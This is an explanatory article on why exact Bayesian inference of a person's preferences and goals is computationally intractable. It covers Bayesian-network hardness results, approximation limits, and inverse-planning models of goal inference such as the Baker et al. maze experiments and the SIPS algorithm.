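# Why ideal preference inference is intractable, and what its approximations get wrong

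## What ideal preference inference would compute

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what the person does. Economists do it when they infer a shopper's tastes from purchases. Engineers do it when they build a robot, a recommender system or a chat assistant for someone who has not spelled out every wish. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that people probably cannot express their preferences about broad matters completely, and may not have conscious access to all of them. An assistant therefore has to guess, and probability theory provides a standard for how well anyone could guess from given evidence.

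In ideal preference inference, the assistant assigns a probability to every hypothesis about what the person wants and updates those probabilities exactly each time the person acts. It then takes the action with the best expected result under those probabilities. In general, this calculation is too large for any computer, so working systems use approximations that need less computation.

### Beliefs about what someone wants

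Let θ (theta) stand for the preference parameters, the unknown quantities that fix what the person wants. θ might be a single goal, or the weights in a reward function, which is a rule that scores outcomes. The prior, P(θ), is the assistant's belief before any evidence. The likelihood, P(action | θ), is the probability that a person with preferences θ would act in a certain way. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the belief after the evidence:

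P(θ | action) = P(action | θ) × P(θ) ÷ (the sum of the same product over every possible θ)

A cook wants either a sandwich or soup, and an assistant gives each a prior probability of 1/2. The cook takes out bread, which someone making a sandwich would do with probability 0.8 and someone making soup with probability 0.2. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.4 and 0.1, so the posterior for the sandwich is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If the cook then reaches for cheese, and that is equally strong evidence, the posterior rises to about 0.94. After each action, the assistant multiplies its old beliefs by the new likelihoods and rescales the results to sum to 1. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, write the rule in this step-by-step form for an assistant that reads a user's messages.

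The figures 0.8 and 0.2 have to come from somewhere. The usual source is a model of noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann choice, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

P(action | θ) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the sum over all available actions turns the right-hand side into a probability. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes β as ranging from completely random choice at zero to perfect choice at infinity. Suppose that taking the bread is worth one unit more than taking the only alternative, a soup pot, to a cook who wants a sandwich, and one unit less to a cook who wants soup. A β of about 1.39 then gives the 0.8 and 0.2 above. With β at 0, the choice of bread carries no information, so the posterior stays at 1/2, while a β of 3 raises it to 0.95.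 How much the assistant learns from an action therefore depends on how competent it assumes the person is. Whether people actually choose this way is a separate, empirical question.

Most of the computation goes into finding the value of each action. Taking the bread is worthwhile only because of what comes after it, so its value is the total reward the cook can expect from taking it and then acting as well as possible. To calculate this, the assistant must solve the cook's planning problem separately for every θ, because each θ implies a different best plan. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the field that infers reward functions from behaviour. Its standard Bayesian method may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times, according to *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024). *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*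 (2019) says this repeated planning is why researchers have typically kept such methods to small problems, often with a reward built from a few hand-picked features.

### Choosing an action, or a question

The assistant must now choose an action. Suppose it can fetch ham or heat some stock, and the right help is worth 1 and the wrong help 0. When the probability of the sandwich is 0.8, fetching ham has an expected value of 0.8 and heating stock 0.2. The assistant could also ask, and since a truthful answer guarantees the right help, asking is worth 1 minus the nuisance of the interruption. If the nuisance is 0.1, asking is worth 0.9 and the assistant should ask, but if it is 0.3, asking is worth only 0.7 and the assistant should fetch the ham. Once the cheese has raised the posterior to 0.94, fetching the ham is better even if the nuisance is only 0.1.

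In decision theory, the value of information is the expected improvement from learning something before acting. A question can remove a lot of uncertainty and still have no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use this point to criticize assistants that ask whichever question reduces uncertainty most. They add that when a user can easily correct a wrong guess, the assistant can also learn by acting, so a question may add nothing.

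The sums above look only one step ahead, while the full ideal considers every action, reaction and belief that might follow until the interaction ends. A one-step calculation can badly undervalue actions that provide information useful only much later. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this limitation of the one-step measure in a neighbouring field. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) formulates the whole task as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in a shared environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows θ. The assistant may base each action on the entire history so far, and the best assistant achieves the largest expected total reward. Once the designer chooses a model of the person, the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard form for planning when part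 of the situation is hidden.

### From two hypotheses to 2³⁰⁰

It is easy to infer which of two lunches a cook wants to make. But if the cook has 300 yes-or-no preferences (salt or none, crusts on or off), there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. A machine that had tested a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶. Laidlaw and colleagues faced an even larger number when they built an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told the design. They put the number of possible goals above 10⁴⁰⁰, while earlier work on assistance games had fewer than 20.

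The number of preferences makes the problem hard only when the preferences interact. If all 300 were independent and each action depended on just one of them, the assistant could run 300 small updates without listing the combinations. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates the difference with a salad bar. Someone who takes every ingredient they like needs only one pass along the counter, but may end up with ingredients that don't go together, such as sun-dried tomato and pineapple. Someone who wants the best combination has to consider combinations, and 30 ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 of them, which would take about 34 years to taste at one per second. The same difficulty arises in inferring preferences when one action depends on several at once. Bread on the counter may mean that the cook likes bread, is in a hurry, or dislikes rice, and evidence for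 one explanation makes the others less likely.

### What the hardness classes mean

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size n of its input. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Polynomial growth counts as feasible, and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, counts as infeasible. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) concedes that this distinction is crude, since it counts n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ as feasible, but adds that it has matched practical experience remarkably often.

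NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them that fast. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Checking a proposed group takes fewer than 45,000 look-ups, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Deciding whether any set of preferences gives the cook's behaviour at least a given probability is in NP, provided the likelihoods are quick to compute.

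The class #P (read "sharp P") covers problems of counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. Computing an exact posterior is similar to counting. To find the probability that the cook is a vegetarian, the assistant has to add up the weight of every combination of preferences that includes vegetarianism and divide by the weight of all combinations. PSPACE covers whatever a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes many problems of planning under uncertainty, because a program can explore one possible future, erase it and start on the next. In NEXP, even the solution may be exponentially long, and checking it may take exponential time. An example of such a solution is a table listing what each of two partners, who see different things, should do after everything that partner might see.

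Some hard problems can be solved efficiently when one feature of the input stays small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved in at most f(k) × nᶜ steps, where k measures that feature, n is the size of the input, c is a constant and f can grow arbitrarily fast. If the 300 preferences interact only within separate groups of ten, and each action relates to only one group, the assistant needs 30 tables of 2¹⁰ entries, or 30,720 numbers instead of 10⁹⁰.

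Theorists have proved that NEXP contains problems outside P, but the corresponding claims for NP, #P and PSPACE are still conjectures, despite two related results in 2026. In October, OpenAI published a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, needs time exponential in its number of variables. Many finer lower bounds depended on it and are now unsupported, though they may still be true, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm is still far from polynomial and gives no improvement for problems such as subset sum, which is related to the salad problem. In November came a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It concerns a function as hard as anything in #P, but whether computers can evaluate #P functions in polynomial time is still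 open, according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

A hardness theorem is about the worst inputs in a family. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem goes wrong on some inputs, but those may not include a real cook in a real kitchen, and a quick approximate answer may still be close. Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could coexist with solvers that work well on the problems people care about, and in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) he asks what, apart from breaking codes, anyone would still need P = NP for. That optimism fits search better than inference. Anyone can quickly check a proposed group of 300 friends, but there is no known check of comparable length for the claim that a posterior over 2³⁰⁰ hypotheses comes to 0.8, so a heuristic that gets it wrong may show no sign of failure.

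### Three sources of error

An assistant can misjudge the cook because it only approximated the calculation. It may have sampled a few hundred of the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of preferences, or planned only two steps ahead. More computing power reduces this approximation error.

It can also calculate perfectly from a wrong model of people, which statisticians call misspecification. Suppose this cook takes out bread whatever is for lunch, because bread goes with soup too. The bread is then no evidence of which lunch the cook wants, but an assistant that still uses 0.8 and 0.2 will put the probability of a sandwich at 0.8. If it watches for ten days while a cook who always wants soup takes out bread, and treats each day's bread as new evidence of one fixed preference, it will put the odds on the sandwich at about a million to one. More data makes this error worse, and more computation doesn't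 fix it.

The evidence may also be unable to settle the question, because preferences are unidentifiable when several values of θ fit all possible behaviour equally well. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls IRL ill-posed, and *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) gives the simplest example, a flat reward, under which everything is worth the same and any behaviour is optimal. The noisily rational model rules out flat preferences for most cooks, because a cook who had them would act at random. But only the product of β and value enters the model's formula, so a cook who cares twice as much and chooses half as carefully behaves identically. That hardly matters for one person's lunch, but it does matter if the assistant has to weigh one person's lunch against another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues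 cite a worse case from Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed in 2018 that even a bias towards simpler explanations cannot rule out that a person systematically acts against their own preferences. If two hypotheses always predict the same behaviour, the ratio between their probabilities stays at its prior value however much behaviour the assistant observes.

Approximation can be hard to distinguish from misspecification. If an assistant considers only ten goals, its designers may have left out the rest to save time, which is approximation, or the true goal may never have occurred to them, which is misspecification.

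Judging a shortcut requires knowing which error it should produce and in which direction, whether anyone has observed that error, and whether more computation would reduce it. An assistant that keeps only the most probable goal treats a probability of 0.8 as certainty, so it should be overconfident and never ask questions. In the kitchen example, it would get 0.8, when asking would have brought 0.9 even after deducting 0.1 for the question. Keeping the second hypothesis removes the error, so the error comes from limited computation. Experiments would have to show whether real systems behave this way.

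### Whether there is an ordering to infer

All of this assumes that the cook has a preference to find. Decision theorists call this assumption Completeness: of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject it as a general description of people, and Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the standard test against it. Suppose the cook prefers neither the sandwich nor the soup, and is then offered a slightly better sandwich. If the original options were equal, the cook would prefer the better sandwich to the soup. If the cook still has no preference, the original options were not equal, and no assignment of single numbers to the options can represent the cook's attitude. The classic example is Sartre's student, who was torn between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. A slightly better prospect at the front would not have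 settled his choice.

A minority of philosophers reply that hard choices reflect only ignorance about which option is better, in which case an ordering exists and the ideal stands as described. If they are wrong, an assistant whose every θ assigns each option a single number is misspecified, and it will mistake a hard choice for a near tie. Its designers could widen the hypotheses, for instance with the interval-valued or vector-valued utilities that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest. Bayes' rule would still work, given a new model of how people choose between options they cannot rank. The second half of the ideal, choosing the action with the highest expected value, would fail because "highest" is undefined when values do not fit on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore confine reward learning to narrow tasks, probably including the choice of lunch, in which people are willing to trade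 their values off against one another.

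## Exact and approximate inference in Bayesian networks

No assistant can list a probability for each of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of a cook's preferences, but it can often say which preferences affect which others. A Bayesian network records this in a diagram and a set of small tables. Each variable, such as "likes bread", "is in a hurry" or "takes out bread", is a node. Arrows run into it from its parents, the variables that influence it directly, and the arrows never form a loop. Each node's table gives the probability of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete combination is the product of one entry from each table:

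P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

A Bayesian network of 300 yes-or-no variables, each with at most three parents, takes at most 2,400 numbers to describe. But the probability of any single preference is still a sum over all combinations of values of the other variables.

### A formula inside a network

Logic shows why no trick for shortening that sum is likely to work on every network. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, uses the formula "neither x₁ nor x₂, and not x₃". Each x becomes a node without parents that is true with probability 1/2, like a fair coin. Each connective ("or", "not", "and") becomes a node whose parents are the parts it joins and whose table copies its truth table, so that every entry is 0 or 1. The last node, V, is then true exactly when the coins satisfy the formula. Only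 one of the eight outcomes does so (all three false), so V is true with probability 1/8. For a formula with n variables:

P(V = true) = number of satisfying assignments ÷ 2ⁿ

Building this network takes polynomial time. A program that could quickly determine whether P(V = true) is above zero could therefore quickly determine whether any given formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem. Gregory Cooper used a reduction of this kind in 1990 to prove that exact inference is NP-hard. Multiplying the exact probability by 2ⁿ also gives the number of solutions, so exact inference is at least as hard as any problem in #P, as Dan Roth proved in 1996.

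### What approximation does not rescue

An assistant rarely needs a probability to eight decimal places. Whether an approximate answer is easier to compute than an exact one depends on whether there is any evidence. Without evidence, the assistant can estimate the probability of an event by simulating the network many times and counting how often the event occurs. In each simulation, it draws a value for every variable from that variable's conditional probability table, after drawing values for the variable's parents. By Chebyshev's inequality, 50,000 simulations give the probability to within 0.01 with at least 95% confidence, however large the network is. This guarantee covers only absolute error. Guaranteeing a relative error, such as being within a factor of two, is NP-hard even without evidence, because such an estimate would reveal whether the true probability is zero.

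Preference inference always involves estimating probabilities conditional on evidence. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even estimating such a probability to within a fixed absolute error is NP-hard, for any error below 1/2. An assistant that ignores the evidence and always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a fixed error bound below that on every network.

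Evidence can make even approximate inference hard, as an example shows. Suppose a cook has 300 yes-or-no preferences, each independently equally likely to go either way. The cook buys a certain box of groceries if the preferences satisfy a complicated formula, and otherwise buys it by mistake with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. The assistant sees the box and must estimate the probability that the purchase was deliberate. If no combination of preferences satisfies the formula, that probability is 0. If at least one does, it is very nearly 1, because each combination has a prior probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰, which is far more than the chance of a mistake. Any estimate with an error safely below 1/2 therefore reveals whether the formula has a solution.

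Simulation is useless here because it has to discard every draw in which the cook does not buy the box. Ordinary behaviour causes a milder version of the same problem. Any particular sequence of 40 choices between two equally likely options has a prior probability of about one in a trillion, so the assistant would need about a trillion draws, on average, to get one that matches.

Instead of computing probabilities, the assistant could look for the most probable explanation, the single combination of preferences that best accounts for what it saw. Solomon Shimony proved in 1994 that finding it is NP-hard. The assistant could then accept an explanation that is nearly as probable as the best one, resembles it, or ranks among the top few. Kwisthout (2015), in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, distinguishes these aims and shows that each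 is NP-hard in general. The table gives the main results, with the restrictions under which they still hold.

| What the method must guarantee | NP-hard even with | Proved by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A conditional probability to within any fixed error below 1/2 | One observed variable and at most three parents per node | Dagum and Luby, 1993 |
| An explanation whose probability is within any constant factor of the best | Yes-or-no variables, at most three parents and no evidence | Abdelbar and Hedetniemi, 1998 |
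| An explanation whose probability exceeds any fixed threshold | Yes-or-no variables, at most two parents and one observed variable | Shimony, 1994, or Kwisthout, 2011 |
| An explanation that agrees with the best one on at least one variable | At most three values per variable | Kwisthout, 2013 |

Sources disagree about who proved the threshold result. A 2011 letter by Kwisthout and two colleagues credits Shimony and states the result for the probability of the explanation given the evidence. Kwisthout's 2015 paper credits his own article and states the result for the joint probability of the explanation and the evidence.

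These aims can also conflict. Kwisthout points out that the second most probable explanation may look nothing like the first. An assistant could therefore find a nearly optimal account of the cook and still get most of the individual preferences wrong.

### Whether approximation is the cure

Many psychologists model perception, language and the understanding of other people as Bayesian inference. When critics objected that this inference is intractable, the modellers replied that the mind only approximates it. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, a 2011 letter by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, argues that the approximations are NP-hard too, so calling a computation approximate does not make it feasible. The letter accepts that sampling programs often run fast and give good answers, but argues that they succeed on inputs for which the problem is easy,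 and that an exact method would also be fast on some of those inputs.

Another defence is that people only behave as if they calculated the rational answer. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford compare this to birds, which fly without knowing any aerodynamics. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) object that NP-hardness applies to the relation between inputs and outputs, so any process that always produces the right outputs solves the hard problem, whatever happens inside it. The same objection applies to a neural network trained to output posteriors directly, on the standard assumption that networks of polynomial size cannot solve NP-hard problems.

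The best reply to the letter is an earlier paper, Jaakkola and Jordan's *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (2011, first published in 1999), which argues that having a hardness theorem for each does not make exact and approximate inference equally hard. Engineers cannot solve many equations of fluid mechanics exactly, but they routinely get good numerical approximations. Jaakkola and Jordan worked on a medical network that connects about 600 diseases to about 4,000 symptoms and test results. Negative findings take little computation, because the program can update each disease separately. A positive finding links all the diseases that might explain it, and the time for exact inference grows exponentially with the number of positive findings. Exact algorithms could handle about 20 positive findings. The difficult diagnostic cases had a median of 36, and Jaakkola and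 Jordan estimated that exact inference would take an average of 50 years per case on the computers of the time.

An assistant would face a similar imbalance if any of several preferences could lead the cook to take an action. Inference from what the cook leaves in the cupboard would be easy to compute, but inference from what the cook takes out would be hard.

Results on this network give each side some support. Jaakkola and Jordan report that an earlier search method worked on cases with few diseases, but the exact algorithm was already efficient on those cases, as one would expect from the letter. A sampling method produced reasonably accurate answers for two of the difficult cases. Their own variational method uses a different regularity, which is that the total of many small influences can often be predicted without summing over every combination.

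The two positions are compatible. Jaakkola and Jordan want methods that work well on large classes of problems, and according to the letter, people who claim success should specify the class. In *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij turn this into four requirements. Anyone who says that approximation makes a model tractable should define the approximation, name the features of the input that stay small, prove that the problem is tractable when they do, and give evidence that those features are small in practice. In their worked example, they prove that a few samples and a majority vote are enough under certain conditions, but for one of those conditions, they know of no study confirming that it holds for human beliefs. The fourth requirement is the hardest for an assistant's designers to meet because it depends on facts about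 cooks and kitchens, which a proof cannot establish.

### Restrictions that restore tractability

The best-known restriction is to networks with small treewidth, a measure of how interconnected the variables are. To calculate treewidth, we link every pair of nodes that share a child and ignore the direction of the arrows. We then add links until every loop of four or more nodes has a shortcut across it, choosing them to keep the largest group of mutually linked nodes as small as possible. Treewidth is the size of that group minus one. A chain of variables has treewidth 1.

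Kwisthout and van Rooij give the time to find the most probable explanation as proportional to cʷ × n, where c is the number of values per variable, w the treewidth and n the number of variables. For 300 yes-or-no variables, that is about 300,000 steps at treewidth 10 and more than 10⁴⁷ at treewidth 150. The medical network has a treewidth near 150 on the difficult cases. In preference inference, actions with many causes can make the treewidth large. An action that depends on 30 preferences links all 30 to one another and to itself, so the treewidth is at least 30.

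The proof that small treewidth is sufficient, as long as variables have few values, needs no unproved assumption. Kwisthout and two colleagues argued in 2010 that it is also necessary, but their proof assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026, so their claim now lacks a proof. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a second refuting algorithm, which, like OpenAI's, also counts a formula's solutions. Neither algorithm will help a real assistant. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

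Kwisthout's 2016 paper collects other restrictions that make approximate inference feasible. One is that the evidence was not too improbable beforehand, since simulation then keeps a reasonable share of its samples even when treewidth is high. Another requires a fixed error, few observations and probability tables whose entries are not too extreme. Extremeness here is the largest entry in a variable's table divided by the smallest. This ratio is 4 for the cook who takes out bread with probability 0.8 or 0.2. In the noisily rational model, with two options one unit of value apart, it is e^β, so a more careful cook is harder to reason about in this respect. If the cook never makes a mistake, the smallest entry is 0 and this guarantee no longer holds.

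Each observation can multiply the number of samples needed in the worst case. With a ratio of 4, twenty actions can multiply it by 4²⁰, about a trillion. When the number of observations has no limit, the problem is NP-hard for every ratio above 1, so a little noise in behaviour does not make inference tractable for an assistant that watches for months.

### P ≠ NP, and what the 2026 proofs settle

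The NP-hardness results rule out fast algorithms only if P ≠ NP. Ruling out fast methods that draw random samples requires the slightly stronger assumption that randomness does not make NP-hard problems easy.

P versus NP is still open as of December 2026. Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity on 3 December that he believes P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". Aaronson (2026) puts his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when the exponential-time hypothesis was disproved, then raised it one point after the November proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

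Those proofs concern the permanent of a square table of numbers. Each way of picking one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the picked entries, and the permanent is the sum of all these products. The determinant is the same sum with half of the products subtracted instead of added.

The permanent arises in inference. Suppose n guests each independently choose one of n dishes, and a table gives the probability that each guest chooses each dish. The permanent of this table is the probability that no two guests choose the same dish. With two guests, if one chooses the two dishes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and the other with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, the permanent is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

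Computers can calculate a matrix's determinant in polynomial time, but computing its permanent is as hard as any problem in #P, even when every entry is 0 or 1. Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent. According to Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, Anthropic's lower bound for an n × n matrix is 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for a constant c, which eventually exceeds every polynomial. The number of operations required may be much higher, since the best known method needs about 2ⁿ, as Aaronson notes.

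The standard exact algorithms for Bayesian networks also add and multiply table entries, and a network can represent the guests and their dishes. So no method restricted to a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications can run in polynomial time on all networks, whether or not P = NP. The theorem does not apply to ordinary programs, which can inspect the digits of a number, compare values and choose their next step accordingly, so it does not prove P ≠ NP. It also does not rule out efficient approximation. In 2004 Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda published a randomized polynomial-time method that estimates the permanent of any table of non-negative numbers to within any chosen relative error. This supports Jaakkola and Jordan's point, because the guests' probability is hard to compute exactly but feasible to estimate.

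If P ≠ NP, any preference inference method that is fast on every input must be wrong on infinitely many inputs, because its designers could correct a finite number of failures with a lookup table. The theorems do not establish which inputs those are or the direction of the errors, which depends on the shortcut the method takes. With the box of groceries, an assistant that searches for a reason for a limited time, and assumes there is none if it finds nothing, can only mistake the cook's deliberate purchases for accidents. Assuming that every purchase is deliberate can only lead to the opposite mistake.

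## Inferring goals from actions by inverse planning

Inverse planning computes the likelihoods as needed, because nobody can write them down in advance for every cook and every kitchen. The assistant gives a planning program a candidate goal, works out what someone with that goal would probably do, and compares the prediction with what the person did. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed this as a model of how people understand one another's actions and tested it with animated figures moving through mazes.

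### A planner run backwards

Each maze was a grid 17 squares wide and eight or nine high. A figure could stay put or move to any neighbouring square not blocked by a wall. Pausing or taking a straight step cost 1 unit and a diagonal step cost √2, with no further costs once the figure reached its goal. For each goal, the program calculates the lowest-cost path from every square. The value of a move is the negative of the total cost of making it and then continuing to the goal, and the noisily rational formula converts these values into probabilities.

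Suppose a wall with a gap in it separates the figure from two goals, A at the top right and B at the bottom right. Going around the wall costs 2 units more than using the gap if the figure is heading for B, and 1 unit less if it is heading for A. With β at 1, a figure heading for B goes around with probability 0.12, and one heading for A does so with probability 0.73. If the goals were equally likely beforehand, a figure that goes around is heading for A with probability 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.12), or 0.86. Without the gap, the same path would be almost no evidence of which goal the figure is heading for, because it would have to go around to reach either one.

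Baker and colleagues compared three versions of the model, which differ in the goals they allow. In the fixed-goal version (M1), the figure pursues one location until it arrives. In the changing-goal version (M2), it may switch goals after any step, with a probability that can be set low or high. In the subgoal version (M3), it may first visit another location on the way. They also tested the last-move rule, a shortcut that requires little computation. Under this rule, the figure is probably heading for whatever it has just moved towards.

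### What people inferred in the mazes

In the first experiment, 16 participants watched 99 animations of figures moving through a maze with three possible goals marked by letters. The instructions described the figures as intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal. Each animation stopped partway along the path, and participants chose the most likely goal and rated the others against it on a nine-point scale. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien travel to a single marked goal up to four times, often with a detour. After each trip, they judged whether the alien would take a direct or an indirect route from a new starting point.

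The table shows how closely each version's predictions correlated with the participants' average ratings, after cross-validation to allow for extra parameters.

| Question | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Last move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the goal now? | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| What was the goal earlier? | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Which route comes next? | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

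The last-move rule did nearly as well as the changing-goal version in the first experiment because most paths pointed clearly at one goal. Its large errors all came from trials with a gap in the wall, at points where the latest step fitted A and B equally well. Participants who had seen the figure go around the wall still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule, which ignored the earlier steps, gave them about equal probability. If the figure then turned towards B, participants switched to B at once. The fixed-goal version continued to favour A because it could account for the turn only as noise.

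No single version fitted people's judgements best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains all the behaviour they have seen, and they calculated that in each experiment the version closest to people's judgements also gave the observed paths the highest probability. However, the correlations measure how closely the model matches people's judgements, which can be wrong. The first two experiments also made the task easier, because the maze showed participants every goal they had to consider.

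### Wanting several things at once

*How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2010) addresses how people can make such inferences so quickly, as does a later journal article, *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2014). The 2010 paper treats each version of the maze model as a Bayesian network, where the problem is to find the most probable goal, or sequence of goals, given the observed states and actions.

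All three versions are tractable because their treewidths are at most 3, 4 and 5, however long the path is. (The paper's supplement lists 4, 5 and 6, which are the sizes of the largest groups before subtracting one.) With three goals and 13 steps, there are about 1.6 million possible sequences of goals. The changing-goal version doesn't need to list them, because each goal depends only on the one before. The program can carry forward one probability per goal and consider nine possible transitions at each step. This result covers only the inference, and takes the probability of each action under each goal as given. Computing those probabilities still requires a plan for every goal, which is easy on a grid of 153 squares and much harder in a kitchen.

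Blokpoel's (2010) master's thesis of the same title describes an everyday case that none of the three versions can represent. A mother hears her son's stomach rumble, then watches him search the kitchen, reject a sour apple and happily eat a candy bar. She concludes that he was hungry and that he wanted something sweet. A program could treat every combination of wants as a separate goal, but the list of goals would grow exponentially with the number of wants.

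Blokpoel and colleagues proved that finding the most probable combination is NP-hard. The proof turns any 3-SAT formula into a story about someone's goals. Such a formula is a list of clauses, each with at most three parts joined by "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Their example has two clauses:

(G₁ or not G₂ or not G₃) and (G₃ or G₄ or not G₅)

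Each G becomes a goal that the person either has or lacks, with equal prior probability. Each clause becomes an action. The person takes the first action if they have goal 1, lack goal 2, or lack goal 3, and never takes it otherwise. The second action works the same way with goals 3, 4 and 5. The states record only whether all the actions so far have happened.

The observer sees both actions and must find a most probable combination of goals. The first action rules out the four combinations that include goals 2 and 3 but not goal 1. The second rules out the four that include goal 5 but neither goal 3 nor goal 4. The remaining 24 of the 32 combinations each have a posterior probability of 1/24. With two clauses, it is easy to find one of these by hand. A program that always found a most probable combination, even with thousands of clauses, would solve 3-SAT, because a computer can quickly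 check whether that combination satisfies every clause.

The problem remains intractable even when each variable has only two values, because the proof uses only two. Watching for longer does not help, because a hard case stays hard however many uninformative actions are added. Seeing only a few actions does not help either, because a single action can depend on the entire formula. This last argument needs a compact rule for the action's probability, since a full table over 30 two-valued goals would have more than a billion entries.

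Having few simultaneous goals does help, because a program can then check every combination. It also helps if one explanation is very probable. A search can then build combinations one variable at a time and drop any whose probability falls below p, the probability of the best explanation. The combinations at each stage are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most 1 and no more than 1/p of them can remain.

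Blokpoel overstates this second restriction by suggesting that it covers situations in which the actions point unambiguously to one combination of goals. The search is fast only if the joint probability of the explanation and the observed actions is high, and that probability shrinks as actions accumulate. If exactly one combination satisfies a long formula, its posterior probability is 1, but Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1986 that finding it is still hard unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-hard problems quickly. So even if the cook's behaviour has only one possible explanation, there may be no assistant that can find it in time.

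Inferring the goals of someone who wants many things at once is again hard because the goals interact, even though each action in the proof depends on only three of them. For example, a parent may want dinner to be cheap, quick and acceptable to the children, and the choices of shop, recipe and pan each reflect a different mixture of these goals.

An assistant could save effort by assuming one goal at a time, but it would then probably mistake a lasting combination of wants for a series of changes of mind. It might infer that the hungry son first wanted food and then switched to wanting sweets, and offer him the sour apple the next day. The changing-goal model in the third maze experiment made a simple version of this error. It explained a regular detour as an arbitrary change of goal, so it predicted more arbitrary changes and matched people's answers poorly. Allowing subgoals raised the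 correlation with people's answers from 0.54 to 0.96.

### Sampling goals and partial plans

Planning for every goal in advance is the other large expense. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, reduce it by assuming that the person does not plan everything in advance either. Their model of a person searches for a route to the goal, gives up after a random amount of effort, carries out the partial plan and then plans again. With their usual settings, each search examines about 38 states on average. The observer's algorithm, sequential inverse plan search (SIPS), needs to plan only as far as the person has acted:

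1. The algorithm draws a set of samples, usually ten per possible goal. Each consists of a goal and an initially empty plan, and all have equal weight.
2. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm checks whether each sample's plan already covers that moment. If it does not, the algorithm runs another short, random search to extend it.
3. It multiplies each sample's weight by the probability of the observation under that plan. With the settings for the main tests, a plan that puts the figure one square away from its true position loses a factor of about 3,000 relative to a plan that matches exactly.
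4. When a few samples hold most of the weight, the algorithm resamples. It draws a new set from the old one in proportion to weight, so good samples multiply and poor ones disappear.
5. An optional step, rejuvenation, proposes new goals close to the person's current state, or a new plan from the point where the old plan went wrong. A probabilistic test decides whether each proposal replaces the existing sample.

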